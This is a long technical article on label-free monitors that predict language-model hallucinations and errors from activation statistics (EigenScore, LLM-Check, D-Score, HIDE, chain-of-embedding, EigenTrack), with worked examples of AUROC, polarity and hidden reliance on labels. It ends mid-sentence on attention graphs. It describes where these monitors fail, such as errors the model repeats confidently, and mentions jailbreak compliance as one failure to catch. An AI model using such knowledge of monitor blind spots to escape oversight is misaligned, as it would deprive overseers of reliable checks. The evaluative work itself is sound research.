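# Predicting a model's failures from activation statistics without knowing what they mean

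## What does it mean to predict failure from activations nobody has interpreted?

A neural network computes its output through a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Nobody has worked out what most of them represent. One family of monitoring methods tries to predict failures without this knowledge, by reducing the activations to a single statistic, such as how widely they spread or how far they lie from those of normal examples, and treating it as a warning sign. This approach relies on activations differing before a failure in a way the statistic can detect, even if nobody can interpret the difference. A statistic that rises before failures may also rise for other reasons.

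In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, who said "I will not go quietly into the night". The model answered Douglas MacArthur, but the answer key names Dylan Thomas, the poet whose line the question misquotes. Their monitor doesn't use an answer key or look anything up. It has the model answer the question ten times, takes one list of activations from each attempt, and computes EigenScore, which measures how far apart those lists are. The answers in these attempts included Elvis Presley, Robin Williams and Robert F. Kennedy. The score was −1.61, above the alarm threshold of −1.74, so the monitor raised an alarm. Two measures based on the model's output probabilities missed the error.

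EigenScore measures disagreement between a model's repeated answers, which often but not always accompanies error. The EigenScore paper's appendix includes an error that the method missed. Asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered the Detroit Red Wings every time, though the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Identical answers produce nearly identical activations, so the score was −2.63 and the error wasn't flagged. When asked about the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, the model answered "electors" every time. That answer was correct, and it also scored −2.63.

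### What the monitor reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its output one token at a time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, write the whole model as a chain of functions:

$$f = f_{\text{head}} \circ f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1 \circ f_{\text{emb}}$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the embedding step $f_{\text{emb}}$, which turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $L$ layers takes these lists and returns revised lists of the same length. The head turns the final list into a score for every token that could come next. A token's hidden state at a layer is the list that the layer returns for that token. In Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model with 80 layers, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so a thirty-token answer produces almost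 twenty million numbers across all layers.

Each layer also has many attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. In "The cat sat down because it was tired", a head might assign "cat" a weight of 0.7 for the token "it". The full table of a head's weights, with one row per token, is called an attention map.

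No monitor uses all of a model's activations at once. A typical method uses the hidden state of the last token at one middle layer, or averages the hidden states over the answer.

The failures to be predicted are of three kinds. The first is a wrong answer, where a right one exists and the model's doesn't match it. The second is a hallucination, which is fluent text with no support in the facts or in the source the model was working from. A summary can contain one even though no single correct summary exists. The third is compliance with a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around a model's training to refuse certain requests. The text the model then writes may be accurate, so there is no obvious reason why a statistic that catches errors should also catch compliance.

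Question-answering studies don't clearly separate wrong answers from hallucinations. Chen and colleagues, for example, count an answer as hallucinated when it doesn't resemble the reference answer closely enough. Studies also treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, counts a refusal as a hallucination, whereas *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets, excludes refusals from scoring. A model that often refuses could therefore have quite different results under these two rules, even if its activations were the same.

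### No known meaning, no labels

A method can use input features that nobody has interpreted, and it can be fitted without labels, which are records of which outputs were failures. These two properties are easy to confuse, but a method can have either one without the other.

DRIFT, a detector from *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), uses uninterpreted features and many labels. It averages the hidden states at each of four layers over the answer, then records how these averages differ between every pair of layers. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gives 49,164 numbers. A logistic regression learns a weight for each from labelled answers, and nobody needs to know what the numbers represent. DRIFT-logp, a related method, also learns from labels, but its features are easy to explain. They are the average, minimum, slope and a few other summaries of the probabilities the model assigned to its own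 tokens. Perplexity, an old measure of how improbable a model's text is under its own probabilities, also has a plain meaning and needs no fitting. EigenScore needs no fitting either, but it uses activations without interpreting them individually.

Labels let researchers measure how often a score was right on past data, and an interpretation of the activations would give them a reason to expect it to stay right on new data. A label-free score over uninterpreted activations starts with neither, so researchers have to justify it by testing it afterwards against labels.

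### Four levels of supervision

The least demanding methods, such as EigenScore and Wang and colleagues' chain-of-embedding score, apply a fixed formula to the answer at hand and use no other data. The chain-of-embedding score averages the hidden states over the answer at each layer, then combines how far that average moves between layers with how sharply it turns. Wang and colleagues define a label-free score as one that may depend on the question, the output and the model, but not on the true answer.

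With slightly more supervision, the method uses a trusted reference set. Someone collects inputs on which the model behaved normally, stores the activations, and gives each new input an anomaly score, which measures how much its activations differ from the stored ones. This requires no examples of failure, but it relies on someone's judgment that the reference examples are normal, which amounts to labelling one of the two classes. The method will treat any failure included by mistake as normal.

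Other methods learn from an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start from the text that a deployed model produces anyway, and describe it as

$$P_{\text{unlabelled}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{true}} + \pi\,P_{\text{hal}}$$

where $\pi$ is the unknown share of hallucinations. They find the few directions in which the hidden states vary most, guess that answers lying far out along those directions are the hallucinations, and train a classifier on the guesses. Guesses used in this way are pseudo-labels. They can come from elsewhere too: Hussain and Kantarcioglu, in their re-implementation of another detector, MIND, get them from the model's own uncertainty.

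The supervised probe, a small classifier trained on activations with real labels, is at the top. The usual example is SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023.

Researchers tend to call any method that needs less supervision than a probe "unsupervised." *The Illusion of Progress* divides the field into supervised and unsupervised methods, and counts as unsupervised both EigenScore, which trains nothing, and HaloScope, which trains a neural network. "Label-free" is used just as loosely. Hussain and Kantarcioglu apply it to MIND, which uses pseudo-labels, and at one point they list their own DRIFT among the methods that need no labels, although they introduce it as a supervised probe. These uses aren't dishonest, but readers can learn very little from either term alone about the labels and training a method uses.

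People avoid labels mostly because they take so much work to produce. Du and colleagues point out that people have to check a large number of outputs by hand, and then keep checking as models and their outputs change. Unlabelled text accumulates wherever a model is in use. Some failures also have no labels yet, since a newly invented kind of jailbreak has no past examples to train on. Probes also transfer poorly. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, concludes that more supervision often improves accuracy on data like the training data while making a detector less portable to other models and subjects.

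### AUROC and polarity

Nearly every result in this field is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a monitor scores five answers. The two failures get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three successes get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failure with a success. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

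If we reverse the sign so that a low score counts as the warning, the ranking within every pair flips and the AUROC drops to 0.17. The activations and the information in the score are unchanged, but a monitor built this way would do much worse than a coin toss. A statistic's polarity is whether a high value signals failure or success, and the formula alone often doesn't determine it.

The sign of the relationship between a statistic and failure can also differ between datasets. Chen and colleagues tested several methods, including the energy score, a standard statistic for spotting unfamiliar inputs. On LLaMA-13B, its AUROC was 0.71 on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 0.36 on questions about a given passage (SQuAD). Flipping the sign would raise 0.36 to 0.64 but lower 0.71 to 0.29, so neither sign works for both datasets. Choosing the right sign for each dataset would have required labels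 from that dataset.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, which is partly why Hussain and Kantarcioglu prefer it. This makes it easier to compare datasets, but it also means AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise for each failure it catches. If the example above had a hundred successes at each success's score, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but an alarm set low enough to catch both failures would also go off for a hundred good answers instead of one.

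### Where labels come in unannounced

Even when a formula uses no labels, someone has to decide which layer to read, whether a high or low value predicts failure, and what threshold triggers an alarm. These choices often rest on labels that the method's description leaves out.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that the best layer was always somewhere in the middle of the network, but that its exact position varied a good deal between models and datasets. When they trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC was 0.60 with one rule for selecting the layer and 0.73 with their own. Their rule uses only the geometry of the hidden states, so it is possible to choose a layer without labels, though most people don't. *CLOSE* (2026), which has "label-free" in its title, detects objects that a vision-language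 model mentions but the image doesn't contain. It trains its scorer on pseudo-labels alone, but chooses the layers using a development set of 1,160 images with official annotations.

HaloScope goes further by reserving 100 labelled question-answer pairs for validation and using them to set the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off that separates presumed hallucinations from presumed truths. Du and colleagues also compared three places inside a layer from which to read the activations. For OPT-6.7B, reading the output of the layer's feedforward part instead of its final output raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73 on one dataset and from 0.76 to 0.81 on another. They adopted the better location, and their main results report the higher figures. A hundred labels is far fewer than a probe would normally use, but using them is hard to reconcile with their remark that the method relies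 on no manual annotation.

Labels can also determine a score's sign, meaning whether a high value predicts a correct answer or a wrong one. The signs in the chain-of-embedding score came from one model's answers on four datasets, sorted into correct and incorrect. Correct answers went with longer movements between layers and smaller turns, so the score adds the movement and subtracts the turn. All four datasets are also among the six used to test the score. This is a mild use of labels, since a handful of examples can settle a sign, provided that the sign stays the same. In *HalluScan* (2026), it reversed for three of the six detectors, which gave slightly higher scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones. One was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The small models tested tended to settle on one popular misconception when they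 were wrong and to vary their phrasing when they were right. *HalluScan* reports the reversal and flips the three scores before comparing results. However, choosing the sign after seeing the labels makes it possible to keep any reported AUROC at or above 0.5.

AUROC needs no threshold, so a study can leave the threshold out. A working monitor can't. Chen and colleagues got their −1.74 by maximising

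$$\text{G-Mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})}$$

where TPR is the share of failures that trigger the alarm and FPR is the share of successes that do. In the five-answer example, a threshold of 0.6 catches one failure of two with no false alarms, for a G-Mean of 0.71. A threshold of 0.35 catches both at the price of one false alarm in three, for 0.82, so 0.35 wins. Neither share can be worked out without knowing which answers were failures. The alarm over Douglas MacArthur came from a formula that uses no labels and a threshold that does.

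*Mycelium* recommends that comparisons report the source of supervision and how the threshold was set, alongside the score. MIND shows why this would help. Li and colleagues list it as "unsupervised", but they trained it on true labels because its method for making pseudo-labels didn't carry over to their range of tasks. This version averages an AUROC of 0.75 on Llama-3.2-3B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who list MIND as "label-free", trained their version on pseudo-labels and found it close to chance on HaluBench, a set of freely generated answers. The models and datasets also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. But a reader couldn't tell from the two category names that only Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained MIND without true labels.

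## Does the spread of hidden states reveal a wrong answer?

EigenScore samples several answers to the same question and relies on them being inconsistent when the model can't answer correctly. Several later methods apply similar formulas to the hidden states of the tokens in a single answer. They need much less compute, but it's less obvious why the hidden states of a wrong answer should be more spread out than those of a right one.

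### From ten answers to one number

From each of $K$ answers to a question, Chen and colleagues take one vector, the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. They place these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$ and compute

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d\, Z$$

where $J_d$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own $d$ numbers. The result is a covariance matrix with $K$ rows and $K$ columns. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each answer's vector, and the other entries are high for pairs of answers whose vectors are similar.

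The eigenvalues of this matrix describe how far the vectors spread in $K$ perpendicular directions. If all the answers agree, the vectors point the same way, so one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to zero. If the answers disagree, several eigenvalues are large. EigenScore is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ after a small constant, $\alpha = 0.001$, has gone into the matrix:

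$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The two forms are equal because a matrix's determinant is the product of its eigenvalues. The constant keeps the score finite, since two identical answers would otherwise produce an eigenvalue of zero, which has no logarithm.

Suppose there are three answers, each with variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$:

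$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho & \rho \\ \rho & 1 & \rho \\ \rho & \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 1+2\rho,\; 1-\rho,\; 1-\rho$$

If the answers nearly coincide, with $\rho = 0.95$, the eigenvalues are 2.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Leaving out the constant, their natural logarithms are 1.06, −3.00 and −3.00, and the score is the mean of these, about −1.64. If the answers have little in common, with $\rho = 0.1$, the eigenvalues are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score is about −0.01. The eigenvalues add up to 3 in both cases, so the scores differ only because that total is split more evenly in the second.

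Chen and colleagues print the eigenvalues for several real questions, which makes it possible to see what drives the score. For the ten identical answers about the Detroit Red Wings, one eigenvalue is 5.24 and the other nine sit at the floor of 0.001. The printed scores match base-10 logarithms, so each eigenvalue at the floor contributes −3, and the average is −2.63. (The base only rescales the score and has no effect on the ranking.)

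Identical text produces identical vectors, so there can't be more eigenvalues above the floor than there are different wordings. The answers to the question about going quietly into the night came in six wordings, and six eigenvalues are above the floor. The smallest of the six, 0.005, probably reflects the difference between "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy", which is only a full stop. The four eigenvalues at the floor account for −1.2 of the total score of −1.61. When answers are this short, EigenScore is largely a count of exact repeats.

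The hidden states add information beyond that count. When asked who the United States won its independence from, the model answered "britain", "england" and "great britain". A measure of word overlap scored these answers as disagreeing and raised a false alarm. Perplexity also raised a false alarm. The three wordings have similar hidden states, so the second and third eigenvalues were only 0.28 and 0.04, and the score of −2.23 stayed below the alarm threshold.

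### The link to entropy

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by appeal to differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous random quantity is. For a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

The second term is a constant, so ranking questions by the log-determinant is the same as ranking them by entropy, provided the answers' vectors follow a Gaussian distribution (a single smooth cloud around an average). Short answers instead form a few tight clusters, one for each wording, with nothing in between. As two clusters move further apart, the log-determinant keeps rising, but the true entropy hardly changes once the clusters no longer overlap.

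The matrix also differs from the one in the entropy formula, which is the $d \times d$ covariance of the vectors around their average. Ten answers can span at most ten of several thousand dimensions, so that covariance matrix has a determinant of zero. EigenScore avoids this problem by using the $K \times K$ matrix and the added constant. But $J_d$ centers each vector on the average of its own numbers, so it doesn't remove what all the answers share. Ten identical answers therefore still have one eigenvalue of 5.24, although their covariance around their own average would be zero. Entropy is a good motivation for the score, but it doesn't prove that the score measures uncertainty, let alone error.

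### How well it did in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, which are now very old models. They used two question sets that supply a passage containing the answer, CoQA and SQuAD, and two that require the model to answer from what it has learned, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each model answered each question ten times. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by the longest sequence of words the two share, was above 0.5.

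These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B:

| Questions | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Lexical similarity, the average word overlap among the ten answers, uses no activations. It predicts wrong answers slightly better than EigenScore on TriviaQA and nearly as well on the other datasets. So most of the predictive power comes from sampling repeatedly, and reading the hidden states adds at most about five points. On TriviaQA, even repeated sampling is unnecessary, since perplexity does as well with a single answer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's answers being only one or two words long.

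The results depend on the layer, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) and the grading rule. Vectors from the middle layers worked much better than those from the first or last layers. Performance dropped when the temperature went above 1. Raising the overlap required for an answer to count as correct from 0.3 to 0.7 raised EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA from 0.76 to 0.84, with the same answers and activations. Later researchers have regraded such answers with better correctness labels.

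Effective rank is another way to summarise the same kind of spread. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, put the answers' vectors in a matrix and take its singular values $\sigma_i$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues one gets by multiplying the matrix by its own transpose. They turn these into shares of their total and compute

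$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The result is 1 if all the vectors are parallel, and equals the number of vectors if they are perpendicular and equally long. Wang, Wei and colleagues interpret it as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers. In the three-answer example, it is 2.99 for $\rho = 0.1$, which fits this interpretation. But it is 1.93 for $\rho = 0.95$, where the three answers are nearly the same, so it can't be a literal count of meanings.

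The method can use vectors from several layers of one answer, but the main tests used ten sampled answers, as EigenScore does. On Llama-2-7B-chat, effective rank had an average AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.762 for EigenScore and 0.759 for semantic entropy. Its lead over EigenScore was also less than 0.01 on Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to its clearer interpretation, but such small differences suggest that the choice of formula for summarising disagreement between the answers hardly matters.

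### Errors the model repeats

All of these scores miss errors that the model repeats every time, as it did with the Detroit Red Wings. Such errors can occur when the model has learned something false or strongly associates a question with the wrong answer. A better formula can't detect them, because the ten answers contain no disagreement to measure. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations can occur at low uncertainty, for example when a model's knowledge is outdated, and suggest correcting the model itself in such cases.

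Chen and colleagues tried to make the model less consistent when it is wrong. They noticed that the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B contains many extreme activations, and suspected that these make the model overconfident. For example, its hidden states had many extreme values when it was asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky", and it kept answering Freddie Mercury instead of Clare Torry. When a question produced few extreme values, the model's wrong answers tended to vary, which makes them easier to catch.

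The proposed remedy is feature clipping. The system keeps a running store of 3,000 recent token vectors and, for each position in the vector, finds the values that cut off the top and bottom 0.2%. While the model generates an answer, the system resets any activation beyond these limits to the nearest limit. The clipped layer comes after the middle layer from which EigenScore takes its vectors, so clipping can affect the score only by changing the words the model writes.

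Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points in Chen and colleagues' four comparisons, and the largest gain for any method was 1.8 points. When they set the clipping limits from the current input alone, the AUROC on CoQA was 78.1%, lower than the 79.3% without clipping. These figures cover all errors, so they don't show whether the repeated errors became easier to detect. Even if the whole gain came from those errors, most of the difficulty in detecting them would remain.

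Confident errors may be more common among models that reason before they answer. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared models answering directly with the same models writing out their reasoning first. On multiple-choice science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67% to 88%. The entropy of its probabilities over the options, a measure of its uncertainty, fell by more than 90%. But its answer probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.70, because the model now gave its remaining wrong answers probabilities about as high as its right ones.

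After that experiment on output probabilities, Cheng and colleagues used longer answers to test several detectors, including EigenScore and LLM-Check, which reads the hidden states of one answer. Reasoning reduced the number of errors but made the remaining ones harder to detect. Performance declined less for detectors that compare several answers than for those that rely on the model's internal states, and the specialised detectors lost their usual lead over perplexity.

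### Spread within a single answer

Almost all of EigenScore's cost comes from generating ten answers, since the calculation itself takes a few hundredths of a second. Sriramanan and colleagues avoided that cost in LLM-Check (2024) by applying much the same formula to a single text. If $H$ is a matrix with one row for each of the $m$ tokens, its hidden score at a given layer is

$$\text{HS} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(HH^\top) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i$$

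The determinant measures the volume that the tokens' hidden states span, and a larger volume is supposed to indicate a hallucination. The analogy with EigenScore is weaker here, because ten answers to one question should agree if the model knows the answer, but nobody expects the words in a sentence to have the same hidden state. The method relies instead on an observed tendency for the hidden states of hallucinated text to be more spread out. It also needs labels in practice. The re-implementation in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) sets a threshold for every layer on a balanced validation set, then keeps the layer that did best.

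In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested what affects the hidden score. They wrote simple responses such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and introduced flaws in controlled ways. They then fed the responses to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as if the model had generated them. The questions covered multiplication, the years of historical events, and the number of times a word appears in a list.

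The hidden score separated correct from badly wrong multiplications with an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC was 0.69 on history and only 0.53 on counting. With all three subjects mixed, it was 0.57, because the score differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. These are the best results from any layer, selected using the labels.

Other faults had much larger effects. The next table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with the subjects mixed. Matrix entropy, which is related to effective rank, is the entropy of the eigenvalues of $HH^\top$, each divided by their sum.

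| What is wrong with the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The number is wrong | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| It hedges, as with "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| It answers a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| It contradicts itself | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| It breaks off early | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Two statistics meant to measure how diffuse the hidden states are give opposite results for self-contradictory responses. These responses are long because they repeat the same sentence with different numbers, while the responses that break off are short. A score that varied only with length would produce much the same pattern in the last two rows.

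Yeats and colleagues recovered the signal for wrong numbers by comparing each response with six copies in which the answer was shifted by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. They measured how many standard deviations the original's score lay from the copies' average, which raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The hidden score therefore does respond to a wrong number, but differences between subjects obscure the response. The correction requires someone to locate the answer in the text and run the model on all six copies, which loses much of the advantage of a single pass. It's also hard to see how to make equivalent changes to an answer that isn't a number, such as "Douglas MacArthur".

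### Counting directions of conflict

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the hidden states of a false text's tokens might spread more widely. If a model processes a claim that conflicts with something it has learned, its hidden states may contain traces of both the claim and the conflicting information. The traces of the conflict would point in directions that the rest of the text doesn't use.

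The D-Score counts how many singular values of the hidden-state matrix are within a factor $\tau$ of the largest:

$$D_\tau = \#\{\, i : \sigma_1/\sigma_i \le \tau \,\}$$

If the singular values are 10, 6 and 1 and $\tau = 5$, the cut-off is 2. Two values exceed it, so the score is 2. A conflict that adds a perpendicular direction of strength 3 raises the score to 3, while one of strength 1.5 leaves it unchanged. Raimondi and colleagues prove more generally that $q$ new directions above the cut-off raise the score by at least $q$, provided they are perpendicular to the existing directions and no stronger than the strongest of them. The proof assumes that conflict adds such directions. It doesn't show that false claims do so in a real model, and a true but complicated text might add directions too.

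They also define the method's target as a text with an unsupported claim that an ideal reader of the model's internal state would consider unlikely. If the model has learned something false and nothing inside it conflicts with the claim, the error falls outside this definition. So reading a single answer can still miss confident errors. It could help only when the model states something false but also contains information against it.

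Raimondi and colleagues tested the D-Score on two sets of annotated texts with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and it did better than the detectors they compared it with. It needs only one pass and no training, but they used validation data to choose $\tau$, the layer and the alarm threshold.

### Does the answer depend on the question?

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty looked for a different pattern. In *HIDE and Seek* (2025), they propose that a hallucinated answer has come loose from its prompt, so the hidden states of the two should be less dependent on each other. Their method, HIDE, uses a separate program to pick up to 20 key tokens from the prompt and the same number, $n$, from the answer. It then records how similar the prompt tokens' hidden states are to one another in a table $\tilde K_X$, does the same for the answer in $\tilde K_Y$, and compares the two tables:

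$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\operatorname{Tr}(\tilde K_X \tilde K_Y) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K_X \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K_Y \mathbf 1)}{n^2} - \frac{2}{n}\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K_X \tilde K_Y \mathbf 1\right]$$

The similarity of two hidden states $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Both tables have zeros on their diagonals. A low score counts as a sign of hallucination.

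The formula adapts the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, a standard measure that is zero exactly when two quantities are statistically independent. That guarantee applies to paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person. The words in a question aren't paired with the words in its answer, so the guarantee doesn't obviously carry over.

The adaptation to short texts causes a further problem. Suppose every two prompt tokens have similarity $a$ and every two answer tokens have similarity $b$, so neither similarity table has a pattern that the other could match. The standard estimator, which needs at least four tokens, gives exactly zero. HIDE's version gives $(n-1)ab/n^2$ for $n$ tokens, which is $0.25ab$ for two tokens and about $0.05ab$ for twenty. With two tokens, the score only ever measures how close together the hidden states are within the prompt and within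 the answer, so it is another measure of spread with the sign reversed. With one token, the score is always zero, so any positive threshold flags every such answer as a hallucination.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested HIDE on six models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 29% higher in relative terms than that of the best competing single-pass method. But the only competing single-pass methods were perplexity and the energy score, whose AUROCs were often close to 0.5. Compared with methods that sampled five answers, HIDE's average gain was 3%, and it took about half the computing time.

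The averages combine very different results across datasets. On Llama-3.2-3B, HIDE had an AUROC of 0.78 on SQuAD, compared with 0.65 for EigenScore. On TriviaQA, HIDE had 0.58 and EigenScore had 0.76. TriviaQA's very short answers are probably part of the reason. Its questions also come without a passage, so an answer can follow naturally from the question and still be false.

### The path from layer to layer

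The chain-of-embedding score follows an answer's average hidden state, $h_l$, from layer to layer. For each step, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compute the distance it moves, $M_l$, and the angle it turns through, $A_l$:

$$M_l = \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert, \qquad A_l = \arccos\frac{h_{l+1}^\top h_l}{\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert\,\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

The simpler version of the score, CoE-R, divides both by their values for the whole journey from the first vector to the last and averages the difference:

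$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_l}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A_l}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

A high value is supposed to mean a correct answer. One unusually large step or angle can dominate this sum, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues also propose CoE-C, which treats each step as an arrow of length $M_l$ pointing at angle $A_l$ and takes the length of the average arrow. They say that it behaves like CoE-R but is more stable. The behaviour isn't quite the same, because CoE-C doesn't penalise large angles as CoE-R does, only angles that vary from layer to layer. If every angle were the same, the arrows would line up and even a large angle wouldn't affect the score.

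On mathematics problems, CoE-C averaged an AUROC of 0.75 over seven models, and CoE-R averaged 0.69. The best of ten other methods, the entropy of the output probabilities, averaged 0.66. On reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension, both CoE versions averaged between 0.63 and 0.67, still ahead of the alternatives. EigenScore averaged 0.48 on mathematics, slightly worse than guessing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden states represent mathematical text poorly. The length of the solutions may also matter, because a single vector from the last token had to represent a long argument.

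The two versions usually agree, but on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-C scored 0.77 and CoE-R scored 0.38, meaning that a high CoE-R signalled a wrong answer. The distance term alone reached 0.75 on that model, so the angle term must have caused the reversal.

A study of image recognition found the opposite pattern, with more movement between layers when the model was wrong. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) converted the activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier, into frequencies and measured the distance between successive layers. The distance averaged 6.99 for misclassified images and 6.86 for correctly classified ones. This difference is statistically significant but tiny, and would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.55 if both groups were normally distributed.

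Arunan then used labels to train a detector on these and other features, and got AUROCs of 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96 from three runs that differed only in their random starting point. Removing the frequency features raised the first run's AUROC to 0.96. These results give little support to the idea that frequency changes reveal errors, and since they come from a different kind of network, we can't use them to determine what the sign should be for language models.

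### Comparing activations with pure noise

Random matrix theory offers a baseline for judging a set of eigenvalues. Imagine filling $N$ vectors of $d$ numbers with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. No direction is special, so one might expect all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to equal $\sigma^2$. With a limited number of vectors they vary by chance, and for large matrices the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range:

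$$\lambda_{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{d/N}\right)^2$$

With 400 vectors of 100 numbers and a variance of 1, the eigenvalues of pure noise run from 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 5 would be evidence of a real pattern, but one of 2 would not. Weak patterns can't be detected this way because their eigenvalues stay inside the noise range.

In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) apply this to a model as it writes. They join each token's activations from several layers into one long vector, collect the vectors for a window of the most recent tokens (25 to 50 works well), and compute the eigenvalues. They hypothesize that factual text has a few strong patterns, while hallucinated text drifts toward noise. From each window they extract 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, their entropy and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

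The noise model fits real activations only roughly. Ettori and colleagues argue that the normalisation inside language models makes activations average close to zero and correlate only weakly. But Chen and colleagues found many extreme values in LLaMA-7B, which don't fit a model of noise with equal variance everywhere. The features may still be useful, but this mismatch makes it harder to interpret closeness to the law as a breakdown of structure.

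The features go to a small recurrent network, which processes them in order and estimates the risk of hallucination after each window. Ettori and colleagues train this network on labelled examples, so EigenTrack is a supervised probe whose inputs come from random matrix theory, and its results can't be compared directly with those of a fixed formula. With the best type of recurrent network, it had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.94 on seven models. On LLaMA-7B it reached 0.89, compared with 0.81 for EigenScore, which had no such training. Using only the best three features lowered EigenTrack's result to 0.79.

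A more serious doubt is that a detector could do well on this data by recognising that a question doesn't fit its passage, without learning anything about whether the answer is true. Each example started with a passage, and the model answered either a question about it or an unrelated question that another model had made up. Answers to the unrelated questions counted as hallucinations. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026), a master's thesis, describes the procedure differently, as swapping in an unanswerable question half the time and having a larger model judge the answer. Under either description, nearly all the hallucinations would come from prompts in which the question doesn't fit the passage.

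Ettori and colleagues found that their detector's AUROC rises steeply within the first few tokens of an answer, and concluded that signs of hallucination appear before the error. A mismatch between question and passage would produce the same early rise, since it is present before the model starts answering. Testing the detector only on questions that fit their passages, including some that the model answers incorrectly, would distinguish between the two explanations.

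## What do graph statistics of attention add?

EigenScore and similar methods summarise hidden states, while attention maps record how much each token attended to each earlier one. If a model answers a question about a passage while barely using the passage, its attention might show this even when its hidden states look normal. Several research groups have therefore turned attention maps into graphs and looked for graph statistics that differ before a failure. Some of these statistics predict errors, but they often measure something simpler than the shape of a graph.

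### An attention map as a graph

A graph is a set of points joined by links. Here the points are tokens, and the weight of the link from one token to another is how much attention the first pays to the second. Since no token attends to later ones, every entry above the diagonal of the attention map is zero. A map for three tokens might be

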